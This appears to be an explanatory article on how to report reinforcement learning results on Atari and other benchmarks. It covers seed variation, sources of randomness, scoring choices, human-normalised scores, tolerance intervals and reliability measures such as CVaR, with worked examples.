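# Reporting reinforcement learning results game by game: intervals, significance tests, return distributions and hyperparameter sensitivity

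## Why one algorithm gives different scores each time it is trained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. Over millions of steps, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to Go, robots and the steering of stratospheric balloons, but they usually compare methods in simulations, very often old video games. The Arcade Learning Environment, software from 2013, turns Atari 2600 games such as Breakout and Pong into a test suite. The program receives the screen image, moves the joystick and collects the game's points as its reward.

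A paper that introduces a new method usually reports its scores on these games beside the scores of older methods. But when one method is trained twice on the same game with the same settings, the two scores can differ by more than the gap between the new method and an older one. Anyone who publishes such scores therefore has to decide how many times to train, what to report, and how strong a claim the scores can support.

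### One rat and a breed of rats

An episode is one play of a game, from its start to its end or to a time limit. The return is the total reward collected in one episode, which in Atari is the game score. A run is one complete, independent training on one game, and in the standard Atari set-up it lasts 200 million frames. Many papers call a run a "seed" because a new run normally uses a new random seed, which is the number that starts a computer's random number generator.

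An algorithm is a learning procedure, and each run of it produces one agent. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a laboratory study of how quickly rats learn a maze. The researcher wants to know about the common lab rat in general, but watching one rat only provides information about that rat, and individual rats differ. Some are lazy, and occasionally one is ornery. An agent is like a single rat, and the algorithm is like the breed that produces it.

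Most algorithms also have hyperparameters, settings that a person fixes before training starts, such as the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the program. Patterson and colleagues call an algorithm fully specified when every hyperparameter has a value. They compare an algorithm whose hyperparameters are not yet set to a species, so changing the learning rate in effect gives a different breed. They also plot thirty agents from one fully specified algorithm, all learning the same small maze, next to ten rats in a water maze, and both plots show a wide scatter.

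A score always belongs to one trained agent, while the claim in the paper is nearly always about the algorithm, much as a researcher tests individual rats to learn about a breed. Patterson and colleagues note that the analogy is imperfect because an animal researcher cannot see a rat's genes or repeat its early life, whereas a programmer can control almost everything that happens to an agent. That control makes it tempting to remove the variation altogether.

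### Where the differences come from

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove the randomness from deep Q-learning. This algorithm, used in the deep Q-network (DQN) that made Atari games a well-known test, trains a neural network to estimate how much future reward each possible action will bring. They found five sources of randomness.

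- The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start out at random values.
- The agent explores. To discover anything, it must sometimes act at random; here it did so all the time at first, then less and less over the first million frames.
- The game may contain chance. Atari games are deterministic as the original software runs them, so a later version adds "sticky actions": a quarter of the time, the game repeats the agent's previous action in place of the one it just chose.
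- The order of the training data varies. The agent stores up to a million past moments of play and learns from small random batches of them.
- The graphics processor (GPU) that does the arithmetic may not do it in the same order twice, and because computers round, a different order can change the last digits of a result.

Nagarajan and colleagues wrote a version of the program that controls all five sources of variation, and checked that repeated runs produced identical networks. Then they let one source vary at a time. Each group had five runs of 20 million steps on Breakout. Each agent's final score was its average over 100 episodes.

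| What differed between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |
| Order of training data | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Chance in the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |

The five agents in the GPU row began with the same weights and drew the same pseudorandom numbers in a deterministic game. Only rounding differed, yet their final scores had a spread of 12%. This happens because a reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data. A rounding difference eventually changes one decision, which changes the course of the game and the experience the agent stores. The agent then learns to play differently, which changes its experience again. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect, and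 in their curves the agents start close together and drift apart.

The experiment shows that each source alone is enough to change the score noticeably, but the table does not reliably rank the sources. Five runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. When Nagarajan and colleagues judged each run by its highest score instead of its final one, the order of training data went from the smallest spread among the five groups that varied to the largest, because one network had at some point scored over 200. The sticky-action agents also played a harder game under a slightly different evaluation.

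Newer algorithms still vary from one training run to the next. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN and its stronger successor Rainbow 100 times each on five Atari games. They rescaled each game's scores to a common range and measured the gap between a near-worst run (the 5th percentile) and a near-best one (the 95th). This gap averaged 17% of the range for DQN and 14% for Rainbow. On a simulated pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the runs of PPO, another popular algorithm, failed. The difference between DQN and Rainbow was still clear despite the spread, since Rainbow's near-worst runs, averaged over the five games, scored well above DQN's near-best.

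### Why a fixed seed does not help

If the randomness comes out of a random number generator, why not publish the seed and have everyone use it?

Fixing the random seed often does not make scores repeatable. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained one Atari algorithm 100 times, then another 100 times with the same seeds, and found only a small correlation between the two sets of scores. Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, trained an agent to pick Taiwanese shares. Repeated runs with one seed on one device covered 70% of the range that 100 different seeds produced in the final test, which they traced to the order of the arithmetic on the GPU. A program that is deterministic on one machine can also give a different result on another, as Nagarajan and colleagues found when they moved theirs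 between two computers.

Engineers can remove much of the variation between runs that share a seed, usually with some loss of speed. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a toolkit for training simulated robots, ran PPO five times with one seed and got five learning curves that coincide. When it used five different seeds, the curves spread apart.

Controlling every source of randomness lets you reproduce one training run exactly, but it doesn't show how the algorithm performs across runs. Agarwal and colleagues point out that results from a fixed seed don't show whether the algorithm would do well with other seeds, and that a seed everyone agrees to use might suit one algorithm better than another. Patterson and colleagues warn against tuning the seed as if it were a hyperparameter. Trying twenty seeds and reporting the best presents the algorithm's best run as its typical performance.

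Determinism is still useful. Nagarajan and colleagues distinguish replicability, getting the same numbers again, from reproducibility, reaching the same conclusion from an experiment that differs in small ways. When a surprising result turns out to be a fluke, an exact replay lets a second laboratory find out what happened. This is a good reason to record seeds, but it doesn't justify reporting results from only one.

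### Ten runs that looked like two algorithms

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) showed many researchers how much results can vary between runs of the same algorithm. It trained a standard algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged creature that learns to run, with identical hyperparameters and only the seed changed. It then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves (return plotted against training time) within each group. The two averages were far apart. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016 when averaged over the whole of training. Read naively, this means that a gap that large would occur by chance less than twice in a thousand tries if both groups came from the same algorithm, as they did here.

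Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one misleading split shows that such splits can happen but not how often they do. Averaging the test over the training curve adds less evidence than it seems to, because a group that pulls ahead early tends to stay ahead. Henderson and colleagues claim only that misleading splits are possible. Islam, Henderson and colleagues (2017) had made the same claim in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, after putting runs of TRPO and a second algorithm into groups of five at random and seeing the same effect.

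Henderson and colleagues cite well-known papers of the time that averaged fewer than five runs, or that ran several and reported only the best few. By those standards, the HalfCheetah plot would have passed for a discovery if one group of five runs had been labelled "ours" and the other "baseline". In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) started from this experiment and asked how many runs a comparison needs. The number depends on the algorithm, the game and the size of the difference.

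### How runs became scarce

Researchers did not always use so few runs. According to Patterson and colleagues, a large experiment in the field's early decades might have involved half a dozen variables and a few thousand episodes, and repeating an experiment that small takes little computation. Agarwal and colleagues plotted the number of runs in nineteen representative papers in order of publication and found that five or fewer became common starting with DQN on Atari.

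Papers report few runs per game in good part because training takes so much compute. Five runs on each of fifty-odd Atari games take more than 1,000 days of GPU time, or roughly four days per run. Thirty runs per game would take over 6,000 days. Some papers used fewer than five runs, and the original Rainbow results came from a single run per game.

The computing required probably doesn't fully explain why papers report so few training runs. Atari 100k, a newer benchmark, allows the agent only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games, yet papers on it still mostly reported three or five runs. Some of the algorithms in those papers do a lot of computing per step, but by then five runs had also become customary.

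### Two guides with different aims

Two works shape most current advice on what to do about this, and they start from opposite ends.

Agarwal and colleagues assume that researchers have only three to ten runs on each game of a large suite and want to compare two algorithms over the whole suite. They want published results to state their uncertainty accurately, so that readers can judge whether new runs would lead to the same finding. Their tools pool the games to get as much information as possible from few runs. When they re-analysed published Atari 100k results with these tools, several comparisons did not hold up. In *RLiable*, a shorter account for a general audience, Agarwal and Castro (2021) say that doing more runs is not a feasible remedy on computationally demanding benchmarks.

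Patterson and colleagues start with one agent in one environment and build up from there. They want experiments that help explain an algorithm, for example by finding out why it fails, what a hyperparameter does, or whether a modification fixes the problem it was meant to fix. They distinguish these from demonstrations, which show that something is possible and may not need a comparison. They think five runs are almost never enough to support a strong claim, and that researchers who can't do enough runs to answer a question should choose a different question that they can answer with the runs they have.

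These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different claims. Suppose algorithm B outscores algorithm A on Breakout. The claim "B is better on this game" is about all the runs that the two fully specified algorithms could produce on Breakout with a given amount of training, and each additional run provides more evidence about them.

The claim "B is better" is vague because it doesn't specify the problems on which B is better. Patterson and colleagues point out that the space of problems on which someone might use an algorithm is vast and undefined, so they consider the evidence for such a claim out of reach in all but the rarest cases. More runs on Breakout would not help. Testing on more games helps, but it supports only the claim that B is better on average over those games, because nobody drew the Atari games at random from a larger set of tasks. Even the ranking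 on those games can vary. Agarwal and colleagues found that the order of well-known algorithms on Atari changes with the statistic used to summarise the games. The order also changes with the length of training. Patterson and colleagues would rather researchers find out why B wins on Breakout, since the reason might carry over to games that nobody has tried.

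## How a training run becomes a reported score

A training run produces many scores, which researchers must combine before they can claim that algorithm B beats algorithm A on Breakout. An agent that trains for 200 million frames plays at least 1,850 episodes, even if every one lasts the usual maximum of 30 minutes, and each episode has its own return. Researchers choose which returns count and how to combine them. They also choose when an episode ends, how often the agent may act and which buttons it can press. Because of these choices, two laboratories can train the same algorithm on the same game and publish different scores.

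### The learning curve

The raw record of a run is its learning curve, with training measured in episodes, frames or steps. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out that the first Atari benchmarks used episodes. In many games a good player survives longer, so an agent that learned early also got more training data than its rivals. Patterson and colleagues give the example of one agent that explores a maze for 9,999 steps in its first episode and another that finds the exit by chance after 100. On a plot by episode, the first agent seems to have learned the maze by its second attempt, but it has had about a hundred times as much experience. Most researchers now count frames or steps.

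The scores on the curve also differ from the rewards the agent learns from. Most agents discount future rewards, so that a point one step later counts for, say, 0.99 of a point now. Many also clip rewards, so a gain of 1,000 points counts the same as a gain of 1. The reported score normally adds up the game's points without discounting or clipping. Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that researchers therefore evaluate agents on a different objective from the one they train them on. He doesn't object, but he wants papers to state the discount factors for training and evaluation, and to use the same evaluation discount factor for all the algorithms they compare.

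### Returns during training or separate test episodes

The simplest way to score an agent is to record its returns during training. These online returns include the mistakes it makes while exploring. The alternative is to pause learning at intervals, run test episodes, and report those offline returns.

Patterson and colleagues stress that online and offline learning curves look alike but measure different abilities. Online returns include the points an agent loses while exploring, so it has to balance exploring against scoring. Offline returns leave those losses out. Machado and colleagues prefer online returns because an agent scored on test episodes could play badly throughout training and still get a high score at the end. That is a drawback if the agent must learn while it is in use, but it matters much less if the agent will be trained in a simulator and used only once training is finished.

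Test episodes also have their own settings. Agarwal and colleagues found that the code for one Atari 100k algorithm, DrQ, made the agent act at random 5% of the time during testing, where the standard is 0.1%. They ran it both ways and treated the results as two algorithms. They scored every run by its average over 100 test episodes after training. Averaging over 100 episodes gives a more precise score for one trained agent, but the episodes all come from the same training run.

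### The end of training or all of it

Machado and colleagues propose averaging the scores of the final training episodes, and they use the last 100. They report this average at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames so that laboratories with less computing power can compare results at an earlier point. Other papers average over a fixed share of training, such as the last 10%. Still others use the area under the learning curve, which amounts to averaging over the whole run, so faster learning raises the score.

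Neither number describes the whole curve. On Centipede, Machado and colleagues show an older algorithm that reaches a high score early and then collapses, while DQN scores much lower but holds steadier. The older algorithm looks much better by area under the curve, although its agents had lost the skill by the end.

The part of training that a score averages over can change which algorithm ranks higher. In Lintunen and Machado's *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), which compares agents on ten hard games, Rainbow and a related algorithm, IQN, swap ranks when the score covers all of training instead of the last 10%. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) adds a tree search to PPO and tests it on 57 games with three runs each. One version beats plain PPO on 27 games and loses on 30 when the score averages the whole curve, but the same runs give 34 wins, 22 losses and a tie when it averages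 only the last 100 logged points.

*ANO* (2026), which proposes another variant of PPO, reports the same runs over four windows. The scores below cover six simulated-robot tasks with five runs each. They are interquartile means, which average the middle half of all scores, on a scale where 1 is the score of a strong reference agent.

| Share of training, counted from the end | ANO | SPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
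| Last 2% | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| Last 10% | 0.941 | 0.931 | 0.908 |
| Last 50% | 0.899 | 0.909 | 0.872 |
| All of it | 0.533 | 0.517 | 0.565 |

Each of the three algorithms leads in at least one row. On the last 2%, the 95% confidence intervals for ANO (0.88 to 0.99) and PPO (0.84 to 0.98) overlap heavily, so it is no surprise that the order changes between rows. But an author who picked the window after seeing the results could have declared any of the three the winner. Patterson and colleagues advise looking at several measures in an exploratory phase, then fixing one for the final experiments. They consider the plateau legitimate for questions about the skill an agent ends up with, and the whole curve for questions about how fast it gets there.

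### Why the best score is too high

Reporting the highest point on a learning curve tends to overstate an agent's performance because evaluation scores are noisy. Suppose an agent's true average stays at 100 points throughout training, and each evaluation differs from it by an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The highest of ten evaluations will average about 115, and the highest of twenty about 119. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the overestimate, so reporting the maximum favours algorithms with erratic scores.

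On Atari 100k, CURL (2020) appeared to beat an earlier algorithm called DER. But the CURL paper reported each run's best result over ten evaluations during training, while the DER scores came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's procedure to DER, DER scored far above the published CURL results. DER also did better when both were scored at the end of training, so the published ranking was wrong. The difference between the two scoring procedures was larger than the difference between the two algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues used their own version of DER with one setting changed, so they did not test the exact published algorithm.

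CURL's paper used 20 runs, more than almost any other on that benchmark. More runs shrink random error, but they don't remove a bias present in every run. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem with SUNRISE, whose scores were the maximum over eight hyperparameter settings for each game.

Some researchers defend taking the best of several runs on the grounds that a practitioner would also train several agents and keep the best. Agarwal and colleagues reply that "train N agents and keep the best" is a different algorithm, which uses N times the computation. The best of N runs is a single run of that algorithm, so a fair evaluation would repeat the whole procedure.

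The original DQN work used a milder version. It tested the agent regularly during training, picked the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network), and played new episodes with it. Playing new episodes removes the lucky measurement from the score, but the score still doesn't show whether the agent got worse after that checkpoint. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) instead averages the last three evaluations, and warns that this should give lower numbers than the common practice of re-testing the best checkpoint.

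### The rules of the game

In the original, deterministic games, an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, an algorithm that repeats the best sequence it has found and occasionally tries a change. It uses the screen only to recognise how far it has got. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

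Sticky actions are their remedy. If the agent chooses action *a* at frame *t*, the game executes

action at frame *t* = *a* with probability 1 − ς, or the action from frame *t* − 1 with probability ς,

where the stickiness ς is normally 0.25. The delay is short: the old action continues for two frames or more in one case out of sixteen. That is enough to ruin a memorised sequence. On Asterix, the Brute's average fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's went from 3,501 to 3,123. On Space Invaders, the Brute dropped from 1,432 to 148 and DQN stayed at about 680.

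Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions hardly affect algorithms that respond to the screen. Their evidence comes from five games, and the conclusion may not hold for all of them. In the Breakout experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, agents with sticky actions scored far below every other group, though under a slightly different evaluation. A common alternative to sticky actions is to start each episode with a random number of idle actions, up to 30. The rest of the game remains deterministic, so algorithms like the Brute still do well. In Freeway, the idle start has no effect.

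**Lost lives.** Many Atari games give the player several lives. The software can end a training episode at the first lost life, which may teach the agent to avoid dying, or only at game over. Castro trained DQN five times with each setting and found a large difference in performance. The default depends on the library: Dopamine and Gymnasium end episodes only at game over, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end them when a life is lost. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only at game over, partly because the life counter is game-specific information. Agents trained life by life can still be scored on complete games, as in *ANO*.

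**Time limits.** Patterson and colleagues tested episode limits on Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley and loses a point for every step it takes. They trained one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. With the 200-step limit, its average return looked much better and varied much less between runs. That limit caps a stuck car's loss at 200 points per episode, and returning the car to the start gives it another chance to learn. Early versions of the task had no limit, and agents typically needed a few thousand steps to finish their first episode. Patterson and colleagues recommend a generous limit that still stops one bad episode from using up the whole run.

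Episode limits also matter when Atari agents survive for a long time. A good Atlantis player can go on indefinitely, so *ANO* stops those episodes after 27,000 steps. It also describes Elevator Action agents that learned to survive without scoring. Their episodes never ended, so they had no return to report until *ANO* added a limit.

A fixed playing time can reduce the scatter in scores. *AtariBench* (2026), which tests models that combine vision and language, gives every model 30 seconds of play. It found that scores for the same model varied substantially more when play continued until game over, because the length of the test then depended on the model's strategy. However, a 30-second test reveals little about long-term play.

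**Frame skipping.** The software usually repeats each of the agent's actions for four frames, a practice called frame skipping, and gives the agent the last four images it has seen. Castro found that changing the number of repeated frames or the number of images had a big effect on DQN. The number of repeated frames can also grow unnoticed. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), the Gymnasium game already skipped four frames and a wrapper around it skipped four again, so the agent acted once every 16 frames, or fewer than four times a second. The paper discloses this and uses the same setting in all its Atari runs, so their scores can be compared fairly with each other but not with scores from the usual set-up.

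The joystick allows 18 actions, but in some games several of them do the same thing. Most libraries offer only the distinct ones by default, which leaves eight in Phoenix. Castro found that the choice of action set also changes the results considerably. *Deep Double Q-learning* uses all 18 and notes that most researchers still use the shorter list, which should make the games easier.

### How long to train

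Frame skipping also makes reported training lengths ambiguous. The standard 200 million frames are 50 million decisions, and the "100k" in Atari 100k means 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames. In a paper, "10 million steps" may mean 10 million frames or 40 million.

Castro lists published experiments that ran for 4, 40, 100 and 200 million frames, and suspects that computing budgets explain most of this variation. He asks authors to say how the length of their runs relates to their research question. Patterson and colleagues suggest checking the learning curve. If it is still rising, the score reflects early learning, and if it has been flat for a long time, the score reflects final performance. Castro also found that the choice of games can change how algorithms rank.

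### Human-normalised scores

Points mean different things in different games, so most Atari papers convert them:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The normalised score is 0 for random play and 1 for the human reference. On Beam Rider, Lintunen and Machado list 363.9 points for random play and 16,926.5 for the human. Wayfarer averaged 5,077.1, so its normalised score is (5,077.1 − 363.9) / (16,926.5 − 363.9), or 0.28. On Skiing its normalised score is −0.99, so it did worse than random play by almost as much as the human did better.

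A raw point adds more to the normalised score on games where the human tester's lead over random play is smaller. The human tester scored 16,562.6 points more than random play on Beam Rider but only 1,187.5 more on Venture, so a 500-point difference between two algorithms becomes a normalised difference of 0.03 on Beam Rider and 0.42 on Venture. Where the human tester barely beat random play, an agent that plays well can get a very high normalised score. Agarwal and colleagues mention two algorithms with normalised scores above 50 on James Bond. In an average over 55 games, a score of 50 on one game contributes as much as human-level scores on 50 games.

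The conversion doesn't matter for a comparison on a single game, because it shifts and stretches every run in the same way. The order of the algorithms and the size of the gap relative to the scatter between runs stay the same. The conversion matters only when someone combines scores from different games.

The human reference, which is based on a professional tester's play, also varies because papers copy the numbers from different tables. *ANO* takes most of its references from the DQN paper and three from a later one, while Lintunen and Machado use another list. Some researchers prefer world records, but Agarwal and colleagues avoid them because people set those records over many hours, whereas agents normally get 30 minutes. Publishing the raw score next to the normalised one lets readers redo the conversion.

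### Scores copied from other papers

Retraining every older algorithm takes a lot of compute, so researchers often copy published scores into their tables. The comparison is fair only if the scoring and game settings match, and they seldom do. Machado and colleagues found that papers often ignored such differences. In Pong, for example, an agent can score up to 21 points in a full game, but some papers started their test episodes partway through a game played by a human, when it may no longer be possible to score that many.

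Lintunen and Machado show how to handle borrowed scores when there is no alternative. Their results for DQN, Rainbow and IQN come from a public collection whose agents, unlike Wayfarer, trained without sticky actions, with a smaller set of actions and with information about lives. Lintunen and Machado list these differences and say that they may favour the older algorithms. A win against those algorithms is still informative, but the size of the gap is not, because nobody knows how much each setting affects the score.

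Some mismatches can be fixed afterwards. If a lab publishes the return of every training episode, anyone can compute the average over a different window, as Machado and colleagues intended when they released their full learning curves. But recalculation can't show what an agent trained without sticky actions would have scored with them.

### What to state

A reader needs the following facts to interpret a score. The middle column gives Lintunen and Machado's choices as an example.

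| Fact | Example | Other choices in use |
|---|---|---|
| Which returns make up a run's score | Mean of the last 10% of training, no test episodes | Last 100 episodes, test episodes, whole curve, best checkpoint |
| Length of training | 200 million frames (50 million decisions) | From 400,000 frames upwards |
| End of an episode | Game over, or 30 minutes of play | Lost life, other time limits |
| Source of chance | Sticky actions | Idle actions at the start, none |
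| Frames per decision | 4 | 5, 16 |
| Available actions | All 18 | Only the distinct ones |
| Discount factor in training | 0.99 | Other values, or several at once |
| Human reference | Named table of scores | Other tables, world records |

If a paper uses test episodes, it should also state how many there were and how often the agent acted at random. Castro also recommends reporting the versions of the software libraries, because their default settings are part of the experiment even when the paper doesn't mention them.

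## The distribution of returns on a single game

Even with a fixed scoring method, scores on one game vary in three ways. A trained agent gets different returns in different episodes. Different runs of one algorithm produce agents of different quality. Within one run, the score rises and falls during training. Papers often measure one kind of variation but make claims that depend on another.

### Episodes, runs and training time

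| What varies | How to measure it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Returns over episodes | One trained agent plays many episodes | How steadily does this agent play? |
| Scores over runs | Train the algorithm many times and give each run one score | What is the next run likely to produce? |
| Scores over training time | Evaluate one run at many points | How much does it matter when training stops? |

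Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, examined how scores vary across episodes. They trained three algorithms ten times each on five Atari games and had every agent play 100 games. On Breakout, the PPO agents averaged 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, but their scores in single games covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. The standard error measures only how well the average is known, and it shrinks as the number of games grows. On Q*bert, the A2C agents' scores fell into two clusters, and their average of 2,425 was among their least frequent scores.

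In one of these experiments, all ten agents had nearly the same distribution of returns. A researcher who ran each agent for only a few episodes would have got ten different averages and might have concluded that some training runs had gone better than others.

Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution, and they point out that extra test episodes cost far less than extra runs. But extra episodes can't replace runs. If a paper averages over *n* runs with *m* test episodes each, then

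variance of the average = (variance between runs) / *n* + (variance between episodes) / (*n* × *m*)

Suppose each run trains a new agent, the agents' true average returns have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a single agent's returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 50. The average over five runs of 100 episodes each then has a standard error of 5. Playing ten times as many episodes per run lowers it only to 4.5, while doubling the number of runs lowers it to 3.5.

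*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) trains agents on a recommendation task and reports the mean and standard deviation of the scores from three runs. Each run's score averages its last 25 evaluations, and each evaluation averages 100 episodes, so the 7,500 test episodes yield three scores. Treating the 7,500 returns as independent would have made the result look far more certain than it is.

How much noise comes from testing on a limited number of episodes depends on the task. On the simulated-robot tasks in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021), this noise was small compared with the differences between runs.

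Fluctuation within a run is harder to measure because the agent keeps changing. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, repeatedly applied one further update from the same trained agent, using a different random batch of data each time, and recorded the returns. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, the returns after a single PPO update had a standard deviation of about 799. A modified version of PPO cut this to 196 with comparable final returns, but it widened the spread on HalfCheetah from 265 to 413. If a paper scores each run by its last saved network, the score depends partly on the last batch. Averaging scores over a stretch at the end of training removes much of that noise.

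### Two algorithms, ten runs each

The distribution over runs matters most for claims about an algorithm. Suppose two algorithms, A and B, are each trained ten times on one game.

| Algorithm | Scores of the ten runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 48, 55, 50, 47, 53, 49, 51, 46, 49 | 50 | 2.8 | 49.5 |
| B | 68, 72, 70, 71, 69, 70, 73, 67, 5, 5 | 57 | 27.5 | 69.5 |

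B has the higher mean, 57, but none of its runs scored near that. Eight runs learned the game and scored about 70, and two learned almost nothing. A paper that reported "57 ± 27.5" would lead readers to expect most scores between 30 and 85, but B has no scores between 5 and 67, and its best run reached 73.

Which algorithm is better depends on how it will be used. Eight of B's runs beat every run of A, so B suits a team that can train several agents, test them and discard the failures. A team that can train only one agent and has to use it may prefer A.

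With fewer runs, B's failures might not appear at all. If B fails in a fifth of all runs, the chance of seeing no failure is 33% (0.8⁵) with five runs and 11% with ten. Without a failure, the paper would report a mean of about 70 and a standard deviation of about 2, and B would look both better and steadier than A.

### Mountain Car

Real algorithms behave like this too. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN 1,000 times on Mountain Car, where the agent loses a point on every step, using the same hyperparameters and 100,000 steps for each run. Most agents ended with a return near −450, and a smaller group ended near −250. The mean was about −425, which is typical of neither group. If every run had ended at exactly −450 or −250, that mean would put about one in eight runs in the better group, and a sample of five runs would include none of that group about half the time.

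*RLDISCOVER* (2026), a system in which a language model proposes new reinforcement learning algorithms, had the same problem on a version of Mountain Car that stops an episode after 200 steps. Each run of its best algorithm either solves the task, with a return near −130, or fails, with a return of exactly −200. Three runs included two failures and averaged −178.6, while ten runs averaged −144.9. If the true success rate is 80%, about one in ten sets of three runs will contain two or more failures.

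The older algorithm in that comparison returned −200 on all ten runs, so its standard deviation was 0. Every run had failed, but a standard deviation of 0 reported without the mean would suggest perfect reliability. *RLDISCOVER* also gives the number of successful runs, which was 0 out of 10 for the older algorithm and 8 out of 10 for the newer one. When a run can only succeed or fail, this count is easier to understand than a mean with a standard deviation.

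### Tolerance intervals

Plotting a full distribution takes far more runs than most researchers can carry out, so Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals. A tolerance interval is a range that, with a stated confidence, contains a stated share of all the runs an algorithm could produce. For example, it might contain 90% of runs with 95% confidence.

A standard deviation also describes the spread of individual runs, but readers can turn it into a range only if they know the shape of the distribution. For B, the mean plus or minus two standard deviations gives a range of 2 to 112. A confidence interval for the mean shows how precisely the experiment has estimated the average, and its width shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows. A tolerance interval instead converges to the true range of the runs, because training more agents doesn't make the algorithm more consistent.

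The distribution-free version makes no assumption about the shape. It sorts the runs and uses two of them as the ends of the range. Working from the general formula in *NCSS's Tolerance Intervals*, part of the documentation for a statistics program, the range from the lowest to the highest of *n* runs contains at least a share β of all runs with confidence

1 − βⁿ − *n*(1 − β)βⁿ⁻¹

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all *n* runs, or all but one, fall inside a range that holds exactly a share β of possible runs. For ten runs and a share of 90%, the confidence is 1 − 0.349 − 0.387, or 26%. A's runs ranged from 46 to 55, and we can be only 26% confident that this range covers at least 90% of the runs A could produce. With five runs the confidence is 8%, and reaching 95% takes 46 runs.

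Fewer runs are needed if only bad runs matter. With confidence 1 − βⁿ, at least a share β of all runs will score no worse than the lowest of the *n* observed runs. At 95% confidence, the lowest score is therefore a lower bound for 90% of runs when *n* = 29, 74% when *n* = 10, and only 55% when *n* = 5. So even if all five runs succeed, a failure rate of 45% is still possible.

Patterson and colleagues trained 50 DQN agents on Mountain Car and drew a tolerance interval at every step of the learning curve. For the central line, they suggest ranking the runs by average return over all of training and plotting the middle run, instead of the usual mean of all runs, a curve that no single agent followed. This median agent's curve was much more jagged than the mean curve, because averaging 50 curves smooths out the ups and downs of each.

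For B, the median agent would be one of the runs that scored 69 or 70. Its curve would show how a typical run learns but not that some runs fail, so it needs the interval around it. The interval is computed from all the runs at each step, so it will not be centred on that curve.

### Measuring the worst cases

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed separate measures for two properties. Dispersion is the width of a distribution, for which they use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Risk is how bad the worst cases are. Its measure, conditional value at risk, comes from finance:

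CVaR at level α = the average of all scores at or below the α-quantile

At α = 0.2, this is the average of the worst fifth of runs. The table applies both ideas to A and B and also gives the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the runs from their median.

| Measure over ten runs | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Median absolute deviation | 2.0 | 2.0 |
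| Standard deviation | 2.8 | 27.5 |
| Average of the worst fifth | 46.5 | 5 |

A and B are equally consistent by interquartile range and median absolute deviation. These measures are robust, meaning that a few extreme values barely affect them. Chan and colleagues chose them because scores during training often cluster near the starting performance and near the final one, and a standard deviation summarizes such scores poorly. But the interquartile range can miss failures altogether if they make up less than a quarter of the runs, so a paper that reports it should also report a worst-case measure.

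They apply the same two ideas to episodes of one trained agent and to training time. For training time, the dispersion measure uses changes from one evaluation to the next, so that steady improvement doesn't count as instability. One of the risk measures is based on drawdown, the drop from the highest score so far. An agent that climbs to 80 and later scores 50 has a drawdown of 30, and the measure averages the largest drawdowns in the run. Unlike the others, this measure depends on how often the agent is tested, so algorithms should be compared on the same testing schedule.

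In simulated-robot tasks with 30 runs per algorithm, SAC and TD3 had similar median performance, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had significantly better median scores than IQN, while IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. The Atari data had only five runs per game, so the worst fifth of runs on a game was a single run. Chan and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging rankings over all the games, but the averages are little help in judging any one game. They also advise looking at each environment separately. SAC's runs were at least as consistent as those of its rivals on most of the robot tasks, but slightly less consistent on HalfCheetah.

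Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, ask the same question about one agent's episodes. They imagine a robot that cooks the best breakfast ever made on 85% of days and burns the eggs on the rest, and another that cooks a decent breakfast every day. Both have the same average return, but most people would rather have the second robot. They propose scoring an agent by

average return − α × spread

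where the user picks α according to how much consistency matters, and the spread is the median absolute deviation over 256 episodes.

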